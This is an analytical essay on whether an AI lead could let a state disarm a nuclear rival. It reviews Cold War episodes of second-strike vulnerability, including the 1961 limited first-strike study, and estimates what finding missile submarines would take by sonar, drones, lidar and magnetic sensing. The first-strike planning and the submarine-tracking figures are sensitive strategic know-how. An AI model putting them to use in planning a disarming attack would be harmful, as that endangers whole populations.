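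Wirtz's best argument is that p would change in a crisis. A government that feared attack would send submarines to sea and move its launchers out of garrison, so its rival would lose the opportunity to disarm it just when the rival became tempted to try. In calm times the opportunity might exist, but nobody would have a motive to risk even a few warheads landing on American cities. Lieber and Press replied that Russian submarine crews rarely patrolled and were losing their skills, and that American sensors were improving, so dispersal might not protect Russia for much longer. Superhuman AI would strengthen that reply if it could track dispersed forces, but otherwise Wirtz's argument still stands.

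The historical evidence is less clear than either side admits. Lieber and Press point out that governments entered both world wars at the risk of losing far more than a city, and that over 2 million Germans died in the first. But those losses accumulated over years, and most leaders in 1914 had hoped for a short war. None of them was likely to lose a city within the hour. Craig and Amadae similarly argue that although Germany and Japan were prospering again not long after they were bombed, Britain would not have been after a general nuclear attack.

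The better evidence is from the 1950s, when American plans called for an enormous nuclear attack on the whole communist bloc if a Soviet invasion of Europe seemed imminent. Lieber and Press write that American leaders thought they could probably win without suffering nuclear retaliation at home, though they were never certain of it, and dropped the plan only when they concluded that surviving Soviet weapons would destroy several American cities. So a small doubt did not stop them from planning to strike, but they were planning for the imminent loss of Europe and never had to carry the plan out. Craig and Amadae note that Washington made major concessions in the Berlin and Cuban crises, when war became a real possibility, despite its massive nuclear superiority.

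The record of small nuclear powers gives some support to the idea that mere uncertainty deters. Ludvik (2017), in *Article Review 88*, observes that stronger enemies have contemplated disarming attacks on them, but none of these crises ended in one. He credits conventional deterrence above all, along with alliances, norms and geography, so the record doesn't show that doubt about a few surviving warheads was enough by itself. Blair and Chen report that Lieber and Press found no historical support for existential deterrence and ample evidence against it. That conclusion seems too strong, since the archives may hold no record of a small doubt restraining a leader.

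### Sheltered leaders and backed-up AI

All of these numbers count people, cities and factories, on the assumption that an attacking government minds losing them. A commenter on the forum post *Superintelligence vs. The Second Strike* questions that assumption, arguing that a state can disperse its AI infrastructure and restore lost AI systems from backups. An AI might then accept the destruction of 99 per cent of its own side if the enemy lost everything, because the remaining 1 per cent could rebuild. The post's author replies that governments which value what they already have, including their citizens, are much easier to threaten. But the author also sees a perverse incentive, because a state that has automated its industry and sheltered its decision-makers no longer needs its civilians for its defence and can more easily gamble with their safety. The author expects this to lead to reckless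 bargaining more often than to deliberate nuclear war.

The objection raises the number of arriving warheads a leader would tolerate, without changing p or d in the formula. It affects the two parts of McNamara's standard, population and industry, differently.

The argument is weaker for industry than it looks. A trained AI model is a file, and copies of it can survive almost anything. Data centres, chip factories and power stations are large, fixed and hard to replace, and without them the surviving copies have little to run on. The commenter gives no evidence on how dispersed the AI industry is or could become. A threatened state could also redirect its surviving warheads at whatever the leader's power depended on, and data centres are much easier to destroy than silos. Scattering the machines over thousands of small sites would help protect them, though it would probably make them less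 efficient. A future economy of automated factories that could rebuild one another might fear retaliation much less. The 1 per cent would also have to rebuild in a world that still contained other armed states. Wirtz warned in 2007 that a victorious United States with an empty arsenal might be exposed to the remaining nuclear powers. Lieber and Press countered that it would still have more than 350 warheads ready at once and over 1,000 within days, but they assumed in their count that no retaliation had landed.

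Threatening a population may not deter rulers who care little about it. American planners long suspected that Soviet leaders might value their own survival and control above their citizens' lives. This was one reason leadership was among the four target categories, and why Presidential Directive 59, which Jimmy Carter signed in 1980, moved further towards threatening the Soviet leadership and its forces. Such threats are harder to carry out after absorbing an attack. A handful of surviving warheads can threaten cities, which are large and easy to hit, even if nobody coordinates the reply. Destroying deep shelters and command posts takes more warheads, greater accuracy and a working command system. To deter a rival whose rulers cared only about their own survival, a state would need a larger surviving force than Sauer's single weapon or Macmillan's eight.

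## When second-strike forces looked vulnerable in the Cold War

No state has attempted a disarming strike on a nuclear power. The closest evidence comes from five Cold War periods when one superpower's ability to retaliate looked doubtful to its own government or to the other side.

### American bombers on the ground

In the early 1950s the United States relied for retaliation almost entirely on the bombers of Strategic Air Command (SAC). Most of them could not reach the Soviet Union and return without refuelling, so the Air Force planned to send them to overseas bases at the start of a war. Soviet bombers could reach those bases. Albert Wohlstetter of RAND led a study of the plan and began briefing the Air Force on it in 1953. His team compared four ways of operating the bombers, from fighting out of forward bases to flying from the United States and refuelling in the air. The team recommended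 keeping the bombers in the United States and using overseas bases only as refuelling stops. Few aircraft would then be within easy Soviet reach at any one time, and SAC could hit more targets for the same money. The Air Force largely accepted the advice.

This didn't solve the problem for long, because Soviet missiles would soon be able to reach the home bases with half an hour's warning or less. Wohlstetter's *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) turned the problem into a general argument. A journal published it in January 1959, and The Defense Post (2024) calls it an instant sensation. Wohlstetter rejected the belief, common at the time, that war was impossible simply because both superpowers had atomic weapons. He argued that a retaliating force must meet six requirements. It must be affordable to run safely in peacetime, survive the attack, receive an order, reach enemy territory,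 get through the defences and destroy its targets despite any shelters. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *The Delicate Balance of Terror*, the lesson for SAC was to rely not on "what we have, but on what we would have left".

General Curtis LeMay, SAC's commander, was less worried. Fred Kaplan's history *The Wizards of Armageddon* (1983) describes a 1957 conversation in which Robert Sprague, an industrialist on a presidential panel, pointed out to LeMay how few bombers could get off the ground in time. LeMay answered that American reconnaissance flights would show him Soviet preparations, and that he would attack first. Sprague objected that this was not national policy, and LeMay said it was his policy.

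By 1960 SAC kept about a third of its bombers ready to take off within 15 minutes, and the first Polaris missile submarine went on patrol that November. Some vulnerability remained. In *Strategic Air Planning and Berlin*, Kaysen (1961) cautioned that without enough warning "few, if any" American bombers and missiles might get off the ground.

The Soviet Union was in no position to exploit this vulnerability. John F. Kennedy had campaigned for president in 1960 on a "missile gap" in Moscow's favour. Carl Kaysen, an economist on his White House staff, recalled in an interview for WGBH's *War and Peace in the Nuclear Age* that the new administration soon found that the gap "had the other sign", meaning that the United States was ahead. American analysts had correctly judged how exposed their own bases were but had greatly overestimated the Soviet force that threatened them.

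### The Soviet force in the Berlin crisis

Kaysen's memo was mainly about Soviet weakness. In June 1961 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, had demanded a settlement over Berlin by December. NATO could not hold West Berlin with conventional forces, and SIOP-62, the American plan for general nuclear war, called for launching nearly everything. Kaysen counted 2,258 bombers and missiles carrying 3,423 weapons. According to Burr's *New Documents from the Kennedy Administration* (2001), the plan would have hit China even if China had stayed out of the war. Kaysen reported that the full force would kill 54 per cent of the Soviet population. Unredacted's *U.S. War Plans Would Kill an Estimated 108 Million Soviets* (2011) also gives estimates of 104 million deaths in China and 2.3 million in Poland. Kaysen asked whether such an attack was "an appropriate next step after the repulse of a three-division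 attack" near Berlin.

Kaysen and Harry Rowen, a Pentagon official, looked at what a small first strike would involve. Kaysen counted 88 aiming points at Soviet bases and missile sites that could be used to attack the United States: 46 bomber bases, 26 staging bases and 16 points at up to eight missile sites. The staging bases could wait for a second wave. Because some of the other 62 points were close together, 41 bombers could cover them, or 55 if a quarter of the aircraft failed to arrive. Kaysen hoped that such a small raid might escape detection, whereas the mass attack in SIOP-62, the US nuclear war plan, was almost certain to alert the Soviet Union in time for it to launch something.

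He estimated that the first raid would kill fewer than a million Soviet citizens, and perhaps not many more than 500,000. That is at most about a hundredth of the toll expected from the full plan. He assumed there would be no major bombing errors and did not count deaths from the follow-on attacks.

The estimates of American losses were much less encouraging. Kaysen put the whole Soviet long-range force at between 1,000 and 2,000 megatons. Even a few megatons on American cities would kill between 5 and 13 million people, because a handful of large weapons could virtually destroy New York and Chicago. A single heavy bomber, which he assumed might carry four one-megaton bombs, could do that much damage. The raid could therefore destroy more than 99 per cent of Soviet megatonnage and still leave the United States with the worst disaster in its history. Official estimates of American casualties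 under SIOP-62 started at 16 million, so if a few weapons got through, the small raid might not have saved many more Americans than SIOP-62.

Kaysen therefore relied on persuasion for the last part of the plan. The United States would hold back most of its force, tell Khrushchev that Soviet cities would be spared if he spared American ones, and offer him terms. Kaysen admitted that whether Khrushchev would respond in time was "a matter of speculation". He also listed ways Soviet weapons could escape however skilled the bomber crews were: undiscovered missile sites, dispersed or airborne bombers, and submarines at sea. He gave the plan only "a fair probability of achieving a substantial measure of success", and failure could have meant the destruction of New York.

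At a briefing on 20 July, Kennedy heard estimates of the death toll in a nuclear war. Afterwards he remarked, "And we call ourselves the human race," according to the National Security Archive's *Studies by Once Top Secret Government Entity Portrayed Terrible Costs* (2014). The American Prospect (1994) cites that briefing as evidence that the military was planning a first strike. This inference seems too strong, because the subcommittee that gave the briefing studied several ways a war might start, and the United States attacked first in only some of them.

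In September Kennedy sent the military a list of questions, including whether a limited first strike was feasible and whether the plan could leave out cities or China. General Thomas Power, who now commanded SAC, doubted the intelligence that the Soviet Union had only about 20 launch pads for intercontinental missiles. He told Kennedy that if general atomic war was inevitable, the United States should locate the key targets and strike first. Kennedy did not comment but asked how quickly the Soviet Union could launch its missiles. The answer, a week later, was five to ten minutes for fuelled missiles with crews on alert and up to three hours from routine standby. A first strike's chances thus depended heavily on how ready the Soviet missiles were that day. General Lyman Lemnitzer, chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, defended the existing plan, and Burr takes his reply as a tacit rejection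 of Kaysen's idea.

On 10 October, Paul Nitze, an assistant secretary of defense, made the strongest case for striking first. According to the meeting record quoted in James Graham Wilson's biography of him, *America's Cold Warrior*, Nitze argued that limited nuclear use over Berlin would tempt the Soviet Union to attack American forces, so Washington should seriously consider an initial strategic strike. With such a strike, he said, the United States could "in some real sense be victorious". Robert McNamara, his boss, disagreed in front of the president.

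Other White House aides, including Theodore Sorensen and Marcus Raskin, objected to Kaysen drawing up the plan at all. In the 1986 WGBH interview, Kaysen accepted that planning a strike can be a first step towards carrying it out, but he thought that having only an enormous plan might make an enormous strike more likely. He also said that he and Rowen "weren't very confident" in their plan and never thought using it was a good idea.

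Khrushchev withdrew his deadline on 17 October. Four days later Roswell Gilpatric, the deputy secretary of defense, gave a speech that let Moscow know Washington was aware that the Soviet missile force was small, despite Khrushchev's boasts. Many historians think this helps explain why he sent shorter-range missiles to Cuba the next year, as a cheap way of threatening the United States. The lasting solution was to build hundreds of missiles in silos. *The New Era of Nuclear Weapons, Deterrence, and Conflict* (Lieber and Press 2016) concludes that by the mid-1960s neither superpower could have disarmed the other.

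In 1961 the United States probably had a better chance of disarming a nuclear rival than any state has had since. The officials who wanted to consider an attack saw it as an alternative to losing Berlin or being struck first, and nobody in these documents proposed starting a war merely because the balance was favourable. Many Soviet missiles that could not reach America could also hit Western Europe. Kaysen proposed either striking those missiles in the next wave or deterring their use by threatening Soviet cities, but neither option offered the Europeans much protection.

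### Soviet submarines under surveillance

Soviet submarines also had a weakness that the Soviet Union could not see for itself. From the 1950s the US Navy laid arrays of microphones on the seabed, a network called SOSUS, to pick up the low-frequency sound of distant submarines. In 1962 a listening station in Barbados detected a Soviet nuclear submarine entering the Atlantic between Greenland and Britain, thousands of kilometres away. Geography also helped the US Navy, because Soviet submarines from northern ports had to pass through the gaps between Norway and Bear Island and between Greenland, Iceland and Britain to reach the open Atlantic.

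In the late 1960s, the Soviet Union began sending Yankee-class missile submarines on patrol. The boats were noisy, and their missiles had a range of only about 2,400 kilometres, so they had to come fairly close to the United States. American attack submarines followed some of them for weeks, and in 1969 USS *Lapon* trailed one for 47 days. *The Third Battle* (2003), Owen Cote's history of the US Navy's contest with Soviet submarines, calls 1960 to 1980 a "happy time" for American submarine hunters.

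Long and Green (2015), in *Stalking the Secure Second Strike*, use this record to argue that second-strike forces have been "far more vulnerable than most analysts are willing to credit". This conflicts less than it seems with Lieber and Press's view that a disarming strike was impossible by then. The U.S. Navy was tracking Soviet missile submarines, which were supposed to be the safest part of the Soviet force, and might well have sunk many of those on patrol at the start of a war. But the rest of the force, which by 1970 included more than 1,000 land-based intercontinental missiles, was still enough for retaliation.

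The Soviet Union seems to have learned how exposed its submarines were partly through espionage. John Walker, an American naval communications specialist, sold it codes and documents from the late 1960s until his arrest in 1985. It is uncertain how much his spying shaped the Soviet response, because Soviet engineers had their own reasons for wanting longer-range missiles and quieter boats. Delta-class submarines, which entered service in the early 1970s, had missiles that could reach the United States from waters near the Soviet Union. Soviet missile boats then increasingly stayed in bastions in the Barents Sea and the Sea of Okhotsk, where they were out of reach of much of the listening network and did not have to pass through the gaps.

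Soviet submarines took longer to become quiet. The Victor III attack submarine of the late 1970s was noticeably quieter than its predecessors, and the Akula, from the mid-1980s, was nearly as quiet as American submarines. American politicians blamed the improvement on precision milling machines that a Japanese and a Norwegian company had illegally sold to the Soviet Union, but the Victor III was in service before those machines arrived.

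The US Navy responded with a plan to attack Soviet missile submarines in their bastions. Its Maritime Strategy, published in 1986, called for sending submarines and carrier groups into northern waters early in a conventional war and sinking the missile submarines there. The aim was to shift the nuclear balance enough to persuade Moscow to end the war. Barry Posen, a political scientist, had warned in a 1982 article that operations like these could cause a nuclear war by accident, because Soviet leaders losing their missile submarines might think a first strike was beginning. Soviet missile submarines were getting quieter every year, and the Cold War ended before the strategy was tested in a war.

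### Minuteman and the "window of vulnerability"

By the mid-1970s some American strategists feared that their land-based missiles were becoming easy targets. The United States had 1,000 Minuteman missiles in silos and 54 older Titans. The Soviet Union was deploying 308 SS-18s with ten warheads each, about 3,000 warheads in all. Aiming two warheads at every American silo would take about 2,100. If Soviet warheads became accurate enough, a fraction of the Soviet arsenal could destroy nearly all of the silo missiles.

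Nitze, now out of government, became the best-known person raising the alarm. In a 1976 article he described a Soviet attack on American silos that left Moscow with enough weapons to threaten American cities. The surviving American submarine missiles were then too inaccurate to destroy Soviet silos, so a president would have had to either attack Soviet cities and lose American cities in return, or give in. Ronald Reagan took up the phrase "window of vulnerability" in his 1980 campaign.

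The Minuteman missiles carried about 2,100 warheads, roughly a quarter of those on American long-range forces, while submarines carried about half. Even a perfect attack on the silos would have left thousands of American warheads, and it was doubtful that an attack would have worked that well. Neither side had ever fired hundreds of missiles at once over the actual routes, and the explosion of one warhead could destroy or deflect others arriving close behind it. In the mid-1980s American intelligence also lowered its estimate of the accuracy of the SS-19, one of the Soviet missiles thought to threaten the silos. Leitenberg (2026) explains that such calculations are less certain than estimates of damage to cities, because cities and factories don't move, while the result of an attack on weapons depends on how two arsenals interact. He also argues that both superpowers had long had so many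 weapons that no plausible loss would have left either unable to destroy the other's economy.

To protect land-based missiles from a Soviet first strike, Jimmy Carter's administration planned to move 200 new ten-warhead MX missiles among 4,600 shelters in the deserts of Nevada and Utah. The Soviet Union would then have needed at least 4,600 warheads to be sure of destroying them. Ronald Reagan cancelled the plan in 1981, partly because of opposition in the two states. He later proposed packing 100 missiles so closely together that incoming warheads would destroy one another, but Congress refused to fund it.

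In 1983 a commission under Brent Scowcroft, a retired Air Force general, recommended putting 100 MX missiles in existing Minuteman silos, even though those silos had caused the alarm. The commission argued that the silos should be judged together with the bombers and submarines. If the Soviet Union timed its warheads to land on bomber bases and silos together, the bombers would have enough warning to escape. If it hit the bomber bases first with missiles from nearby submarines, the explosions would leave no doubt that an attack was under way, and the president could launch the Minuteman missiles before the slower warheads aimed at the silos arrived. The second argument depends on launch on warning or something close to it. For the longer term the commission also recommended a small single-warhead missile, which would be a less attractive target. Congress paid for only 50 MX missiles, and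 the small missile never entered service.

The silos were no harder to destroy in 1984 than in 1980, so the window closed mainly because Washington changed its judgement. A country that exaggerates its own vulnerability can spend years and billions of dollars closing a gap that its rival may not have seen as an opportunity. The National Security Archive's *New Evidence on the Origins of Overkill* (2007) reports that Soviet generals interviewed after the Cold War had consistently feared the opposite, an American first strike in a crisis, and had thought for years that they needed an option to strike pre-emptively.

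### Soviet fear of a surprise attack

That fear became intense in the early 1980s. In 1979 NATO decided to deploy new American missiles in Western Europe, including 108 Pershing IIs, which could reach the western Soviet Union in under ten minutes. American officials said the Pershing II could not reach Moscow, but Soviet officials did not believe them and feared decapitation. The Pershings were nearly useless for attacking the Soviet arsenal, because most Soviet intercontinental missiles were out of range and there were more than ten silos for every Pershing.

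In 1981 the KGB and Soviet military intelligence began a programme called VRYAN, from the Russian initials for a surprise nuclear missile attack. Officers abroad were to watch for signs that Western governments were preparing for war, such as lights burning late in ministries and unusual activity at blood banks. Much of what Western historians know about the programme comes from Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who worked for British intelligence. He said officers in London did not believe an attack was coming but reported the signs anyway because Moscow had asked for them.

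The KGB also used a computer model that scored Soviet strength on a scale with the United States set at 100. According to a 1990 report by the President's Foreign Intelligence Advisory Board, a score of about 60 counted as reasonably safe and 40 as dangerously inferior, and by 1984 the score had fallen to about 45. Nobody outside the KGB knows how much weight Soviet leaders gave the score. The model is an early example of a government using a computer to estimate whether it was about to lose its deterrent.

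The first Pershing IIs arrived in West Germany in November 1983. That month NATO held Able Archer 83, a yearly command exercise in which staffs rehearsed the release of nuclear weapons. Some Soviet air units in East Germany and Poland went on higher alert. Lieutenant General Leonard Perroots, who ran intelligence for the US Air Force in Europe, advised against raising American readiness in response. The advisory board concluded in its report that the United States might unintentionally have put relations with the Soviet Union "on a hair trigger", and it considered Perroots's decision fortunate.

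Other evidence makes the episode look less dangerous. A US intelligence estimate of May 1984 judged that Soviet leaders did not believe war was imminent. The historian Simon Miles went further in *The War Scare That Wasn't* (2020). He argued from Eastern bloc archives that the leadership did not fear an attack during the exercise, and that VRYAN was a slow bureaucratic project still being built. The alert of the air units and the long-term anxiety about a first strike are much better established than the claim that Moscow nearly launched its missiles. But the skeptics rely partly on a lack of evidence, and the most sensitive Soviet military records remain closed.

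Soviet leaders responded to the weakness they perceived by relying more on launching quickly, building a back-up system called Perimeter to transmit launch orders, and eventually signing the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces Treaty of 1987, which eliminated the Pershing II. Even with a secure arsenal of thousands of warheads, the Soviet Union might have launched first to pre-empt an attack that the United States had no intention of making.

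### How quickly the weaknesses closed

In each case the repair took years.

| Force | Weakness, and when it became serious | Main repair | Time taken |
|---|---|---|---|
| American bombers | Exposed bases, early 1950s | Bombers on alert and submarines at sea, 1960 | about 7 years |
| Soviet long-range force | Few missiles, late 1950s | Hundreds of silos, mid-1960s | about 7 years |
| Soviet missile submarines | Noise and short range, late 1960s | Longer-range missiles from the early 1970s, quieter boats by the 1980s | about 5 to 15 years |
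| Minuteman silos | More accurate Soviet warheads, mid-1970s | Scowcroft's reassessment, 1983 | about 8 years |
| Soviet command posts | Pershing II, 1983 | Treaty, 1987 | about 4 years |

Repairs this slow were enough because the threats also grew slowly. Rivals had to build bombers, missiles and submarines in large numbers, which usually took years. The threatened state could begin its response before the threat was fully in place, sometimes well before. NATO, for example, announced the Pershing II four years before deploying it.

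AI might remove that margin. Pimpale estimates that a leading state would need two to five years to break out, which is less time than most of the repairs in the table took. The threatened state could do some things faster, such as dispersing its forces or putting more bombers on alert, and it could use its own AI to help with the rest. But no state completed a major rebuilding of its nuclear force in a year or two during the Cold War.

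The cases also provide little evidence of what a leader would do with a complete disarming capability. Washington never had one, even in 1961, and Moscow never came close. Fear of the surviving weapons is enough to explain why nobody attacked, so the cases can't show whether moral restraint would have held without that fear.

Of the five cases, the submarine one probably most resembles what AI might do. American listening improved through better sound processing as well as new hardware, and the Soviet Union could not see the improvements in processing by satellite. It had time to respond because submarines were only part of its nuclear force and because a spy told it a good deal about what the Americans could hear.

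## Finding ballistic missile submarines

American attack submarines could trail Soviet missile submarines in the 1970s because the Soviet boats were noisy. Missile submarines have become much quieter since then, and writers on AI and deterrence disagree about whether a large AI lead would let an attacker find them again. The United States, Britain and France have the most at stake because they rely most heavily on submarines.

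An attacker has to detect every missile submarine at sea, distinguish it from whales, trawlers and decoys, track it without a long break, and destroy it. The attacker also has to destroy all the submarines at nearly the same moment, because the loss of one could prompt the others to fire. Pimpale writes that the attacker must know every submarine's location in real time and destroy them all within minutes.

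Tracking has to be nearly continuous because the area where a submarine could be grows quickly after contact is lost. A boat moving at 10 kilometres an hour could be anywhere in a circle of about 300 square kilometres after one hour and about 180,000 square kilometres after a day. Small failure rates at each step also add up across a fleet. If eight boats are at sea and the attacker has an independent 95 per cent chance of completing each of the four steps for each boat, it has an 81 per cent chance of completing all four for a particular boat but only a 19 per cent chance of doing so for all eight. At 99 per cent per step, its chance for all eight rises to 72 per cent.

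### Why navies listen

Seawater conducts electricity, so it absorbs radio waves. A radar beam loses most of its strength within a few millimetres of the surface. Blue-green light and very-low-frequency radio waves reach tens of metres down. Low-frequency sound can travel thousands of kilometres, and a submarine always makes some, because its reactor drives pumps and turbines and its propeller churns the water. Passive sonar picks up that sound with hydrophones (underwater microphones). Active sonar sends out a pulse and detects the echo.

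The passive sonar equation determines whether a listener will hear a boat. In words, the margin for detection is the loudness of the boat, minus the loss on the way, minus the background noise left after the listening array has filtered some of it out, minus the amount by which a signal must stand out before anyone can call it a detection. In symbols,

SE = SL − TL − (NL − AG) − DT

where SE is the signal excess, SL the source level, TL the transmission loss, NL the noise level, AG the array gain and DT the detection threshold. All of them are in decibels (dB), a logarithmic scale on which 10 dB means a tenfold change in power and 20 dB a hundredfold change. By convention, a signal excess of zero gives the listener an even chance of detection.

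The simplest model of transmission loss (TL) is spherical spreading, in which sound spreads equally in all directions and TL = 20 log₁₀(r), with r the distance in metres. Doubling the distance then adds 20 log₁₀(2), or 6 dB, of loss. Any 6 dB gain, whether from a larger array, a better algorithm or a quieter sea, therefore doubles the detection range, and making the submarine 6 dB quieter halves it.

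Real seas are much less regular than the spherical model assumes. *Undersea nuclear forces* (Stefanick, 2025) collects measurements from the seas where Russian and Chinese submarines probably patrol. Off Hainan island, transmission loss changes by 20 to 30 dB with small changes of direction. Noise in the deep South China Sea varies by a factor of 100 between winter and summer, and noise in the Barents Sea has recently risen by about 10 dB a decade as shipping has grown. Under the spherical model, a 20 dB change alters the detection range tenfold. Stefanick concludes that such variations can matter more than decades of work on quieting submarines.

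He also cites a Chinese naval study of how far away American sensors might detect a Chinese submarine in the Miyako Strait, between Taiwan and Okinawa. For a slow submarine, the estimates are 5 to 63 kilometres for a large seabed array and 1 to 6 kilometres for an array towed behind a ship. American ballistic missile submarines are probably the quietest nuclear submarines in the world, so a Chinese sensor would have to be closer to detect one. In 2009 a British and a French ballistic missile submarine collided in the Atlantic.

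### Counting sensors for an ocean

Suppose American boats patrol 40 million square kilometres, about a ninth of the world's ocean. A sensor that detects a boat 10 kilometres away covers a circle of 314 square kilometres, so covering the whole area takes about 127,000 sensors. With a range of 20 kilometres, it takes about 32,000. The table extends the calculation, assuming that sound spreads spherically.

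| Gain over the starting point | Detection range | Sensors for 40 million km² |
|---|---|---|
| none | 10 km | 127,000 |
| 6 dB | 20 km | 32,000 |
| 10 dB | 32 km | 12,700 |
| 20 dB | 100 km | 1,270 |

A tenfold improvement in processing gain, measured in power, cuts the number of sensors needed tenfold, which saves as much as a tenfold cut in the price of a sensor. At $1 million each, the 127,000 sensors would cost $127 billion, which a great power could pay over several years. A 10 dB rise in background noise would raise the number to 1.27 million.

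These are lower bounds. Circles have to overlap to leave no gaps, which adds at least a fifth to the number of sensors. Detection range also changes with the depth of the boat and the temperature of the water, so a network designed for average conditions would have gaps that move with the weather and the seasons. Because the boats move, the network also has to identify a faint contact at one sensor and another two hours later at a sensor 20 kilometres away as the same submarine.

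False alarms make that harder. Any detector sensitive enough to catch a faint boat will sometimes mistake noise for one. If each of 127,000 sensors made one decision a minute, and one decision in a million was a false alarm, the network would produce about 180 false contacts a day, against perhaps eight real boats. Tracking software would link some of these into false tracks. Stefanick cites theoretical work showing that above a certain density of false alarms, a tracker can lose its targets even with unlimited computing power. The threshold depends on the system, so the theory doesn't show that a very good network would cross it. Stefanick also notes that false alarms barely slow a search if the searcher can check each one quickly enough.

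The sensors must also send back their data. Radio does not carry far through seawater, so a sensor needs a cable, a buoy at the surface or a loud acoustic signal, and an enemy can find or disrupt any of these. In 2021 the operators of a Norwegian undersea surveillance network found that its cables had been cut. The best tracking methods combine raw data from many sensors before testing for a target. This detects faint signals better, but it needs much more communication capacity than sending short contact reports.

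### Sonar and AI

The most recent broad assessment is Eli Sanchez's *Seeing Through “Transparent Oceans”* (2026), published in *International Security*. It examines whether quantum sensors, AI, space-based sensors and advanced acoustics would make missile submarines vulnerable to a disarming strike. Sanchez finds that only one application improves detection, the use of AI to process passive sonar signals, and that this gain is "evolutionary rather than revolutionary". He thinks a threat to missile submarines is highly unlikely to emerge in the coming decades. The Belfer Center's summary limits this conclusion to submarine forces that are survivable now, so it offers less reassurance to a navy whose submarines are already easy to follow.

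Better processing raises the array gain or lowers the detection threshold in the sonar equation, but both have known limits. For a known signal in steady random noise, engineers have had the best possible detector since the 1940s, and no AI can beat it with the same data. Listening longer also helps, but a passive detector that adds up energy over time must listen about 16 times as long to gain 6 dB, and the submarine moves in the meantime. Longer arrays collect more signal, but fluctuations in the ocean scramble the sound along them and reduce the benefit.

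AI can help because, unlike in the textbook problem, the noise isn't steady and the listener doesn't know exactly what the submarine sounds like. According to Stefanick, the most successful uses of neural networks in this field combine them with models of ocean physics and conventional signal processing. They still do worse when the signal is weak compared with the noise, and nobody has published a comprehensive test of how well they work when ocean conditions change. These limits don't rule out a gain of several decibels. A 6 dB gain would be incremental by sonar engineering standards, but it would cut the number of sensors needed to a quarter.

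AI could also monitor hydrophones at low cost, which would remove an objection to very large networks. No navy could employ enough analysts to follow 127,000 hydrophones, so designers have had little reason to consider networks of that size.

Navies have also turned towards active sonar as submarines have become quieter, since an echo doesn't depend on how much noise the target makes. But a submarine can hear a pulse from much farther away than the sender can hear the echo, so it has warning and can turn away. Navies can reduce this problem by using a few loud sources and many separate receivers that the submarine can't hear. This is practical in waters that a navy controls, where it doesn't matter if everyone hears the sources.

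### Underwater drones

A drone that followed a missile submarine out of port would not have to search for it. The Center for Maritime Strategy's *Unmanned Vessels Threaten to Undermine the Sea-Based Deterrent* argues that AI could eventually coordinate swarms of cheap unmanned vessels to find and trail submarines on patrol, or to form a surveillance net across an ocean. The article says that sending data through deep water in real time is still a distant goal, and suggests that a drone could relay messages through seabed stations or surface to transmit.

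Endurance is a problem for a drone that has to keep up with a submarine. Stefanick cites a Chinese calculation that a large drone with an improved power source could travel about 2,780 kilometres at 9.3 kilometres an hour, or for about twelve and a half days. Following a British boat through a patrol of 150 to 200 days would therefore take 12 to 16 drones, each handing over to the next without losing contact. Passive sonar also gives only the direction of a sound, so a drone has to manoeuvre to work out the distance, and it needs to be faster than its target to do that for long.

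Stefanick calculates how many drones a relay would need to trail a submarine in the open ocean. Because the submarine chooses the route, a replacement has to be within reach wherever the first drone runs low on power. If drones can communicate over 10 kilometres and the patrol area covers 10 million square kilometres, the relay needs about 100,000 drones on a 10-kilometre grid, plus many more in transit or repair. He thinks 10 kilometres is generous, since a signal loud enough to carry that far would probably alert the submarine.

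That number depends almost entirely on the communication range, so the calculation is less decisive than it looks. If the trailing drone could release a small buoy and call for a replacement by satellite, the replacements could wait 200 kilometres apart, and 250 of them would cover the same area. The replacement would then have to travel for hours and find the boat again, and the buoy might give the drone away, but much better engineers might solve these design problems. Stefanick's stronger objection is that a small drone has little room for the machinery mounts and other measures that keep a submarine quiet, and its own noise interferes with its listening. If engineers add those measures and a small reactor, he expects the drone to approach an attack submarine in size and cost.

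### Radar, lidar and magnetism

Satellite radar cannot detect a deep submarine directly, but it might detect the submarine's effects on the surface. A moving hull leaves a turbulent wake and makes internal waves, which are slow undulations between layers of water of different density. These sometimes reach the surface and alter its roughness. Synthetic-aperture radar, which combines many echoes along a satellite's path into a sharp image, can record such changes through clouds and at night. American and Soviet scientists worked on the idea from the 1970s. In recent Chinese simulations quoted by Stefanick, the wake can show up under suitable conditions, but the chance drops dramatically when the body is slow or deep, when the wind is strong, or when the radar's distance is large relative to its speed, as it is on a satellite. A missile submarine on patrol moves slowly at considerable depth.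 Stefanick finds no evidence that satellite radar could detect one reliably without too many false alarms.

Lidar detects objects by the laser pulses they reflect. Blue-green light can penetrate seawater, but it fades exponentially. In fairly clear ocean water it loses about 63 per cent of its strength every 25 metres, so a pulse that travels 100 metres down and back has about one three-thousandth of its strength left, before counting scattering and the small share that the hull reflects. A laser just able to detect a hull at 100 metres would need about 3,000 times the power to detect it at 200 metres. The US Navy says only that its submarines can dive below 800 feet, or about 240 metres.

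Stefanick estimates that a satellite would need to fire about 2,000 laser pulses a second, at a joule or more each, to hit a submarine with three pulses while passing over it. That is about 2 kilowatts or more of laser light for a single narrow line across the sea. Lines 100 metres apart would cross most boats. By a rough calculation, covering 40 million square kilometres once a day would take about 8,000 such lasers in orbit, and covering it every hour would take about 200,000. Clouds would still block the view, and they cover between half and four-fifths of the sky over the Taiwan Strait. A decoy 10 metres wide would look much like a submarine, and a weak light near the surface could blind the sensor or create false echoes.

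Magnetic sensors detect the distortion that a submarine's steel hull causes in the Earth's magnetic field. Water and cloud do not block this distortion, but it weakens with the cube of the distance, and typical sensors work at about a kilometre. Some researchers claim that quantum magnetometers, which use individual atoms or superconducting circuits to measure fields, could reach six kilometres. That would require 216 times the sensitivity, and such a sensor would also pick up more natural disturbances and weaker decoys. The hull's electric fields stand out from natural noise only within tens of metres. The best gravity measurements from ships and aircraft have a resolution of 1 to 10 kilometres, too coarse to detect a submarine about 170 metres long.

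Stefanick expects quantum sensors to be most useful for guarding a navy's own waters, where their short range matters less. *Quantum Sensing and the Future of Warfare*, a paper from the Washington think tank CSIS that calls for a coherent American quantum programme, reports that China is testing seabed sensors to track submarines.

### The case that the oceans will become transparent

Others disagree with Sanchez and Stefanick and expect detection to overcome concealment. Bradbury, Bainbridge and colleagues ask in *Transparent Oceans?*, a study from the Australian National University, whether future science and technology will expose missile submarines, and warn in their subtitle that countering detection "may be insuperable". Asia Times reports that the engineer David Stupples expects AI and new sensors to make the oceans transparent by the mid-2030s, much as radar did for the skies.

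Pimpale points out that missile submarines are slow, so they survive mostly because nobody knows where they are. If AI made known technologies as cheap as he expects, a state might be able to afford dense constellations of radar and lidar satellites and large fleets of underwater drones to search for them.

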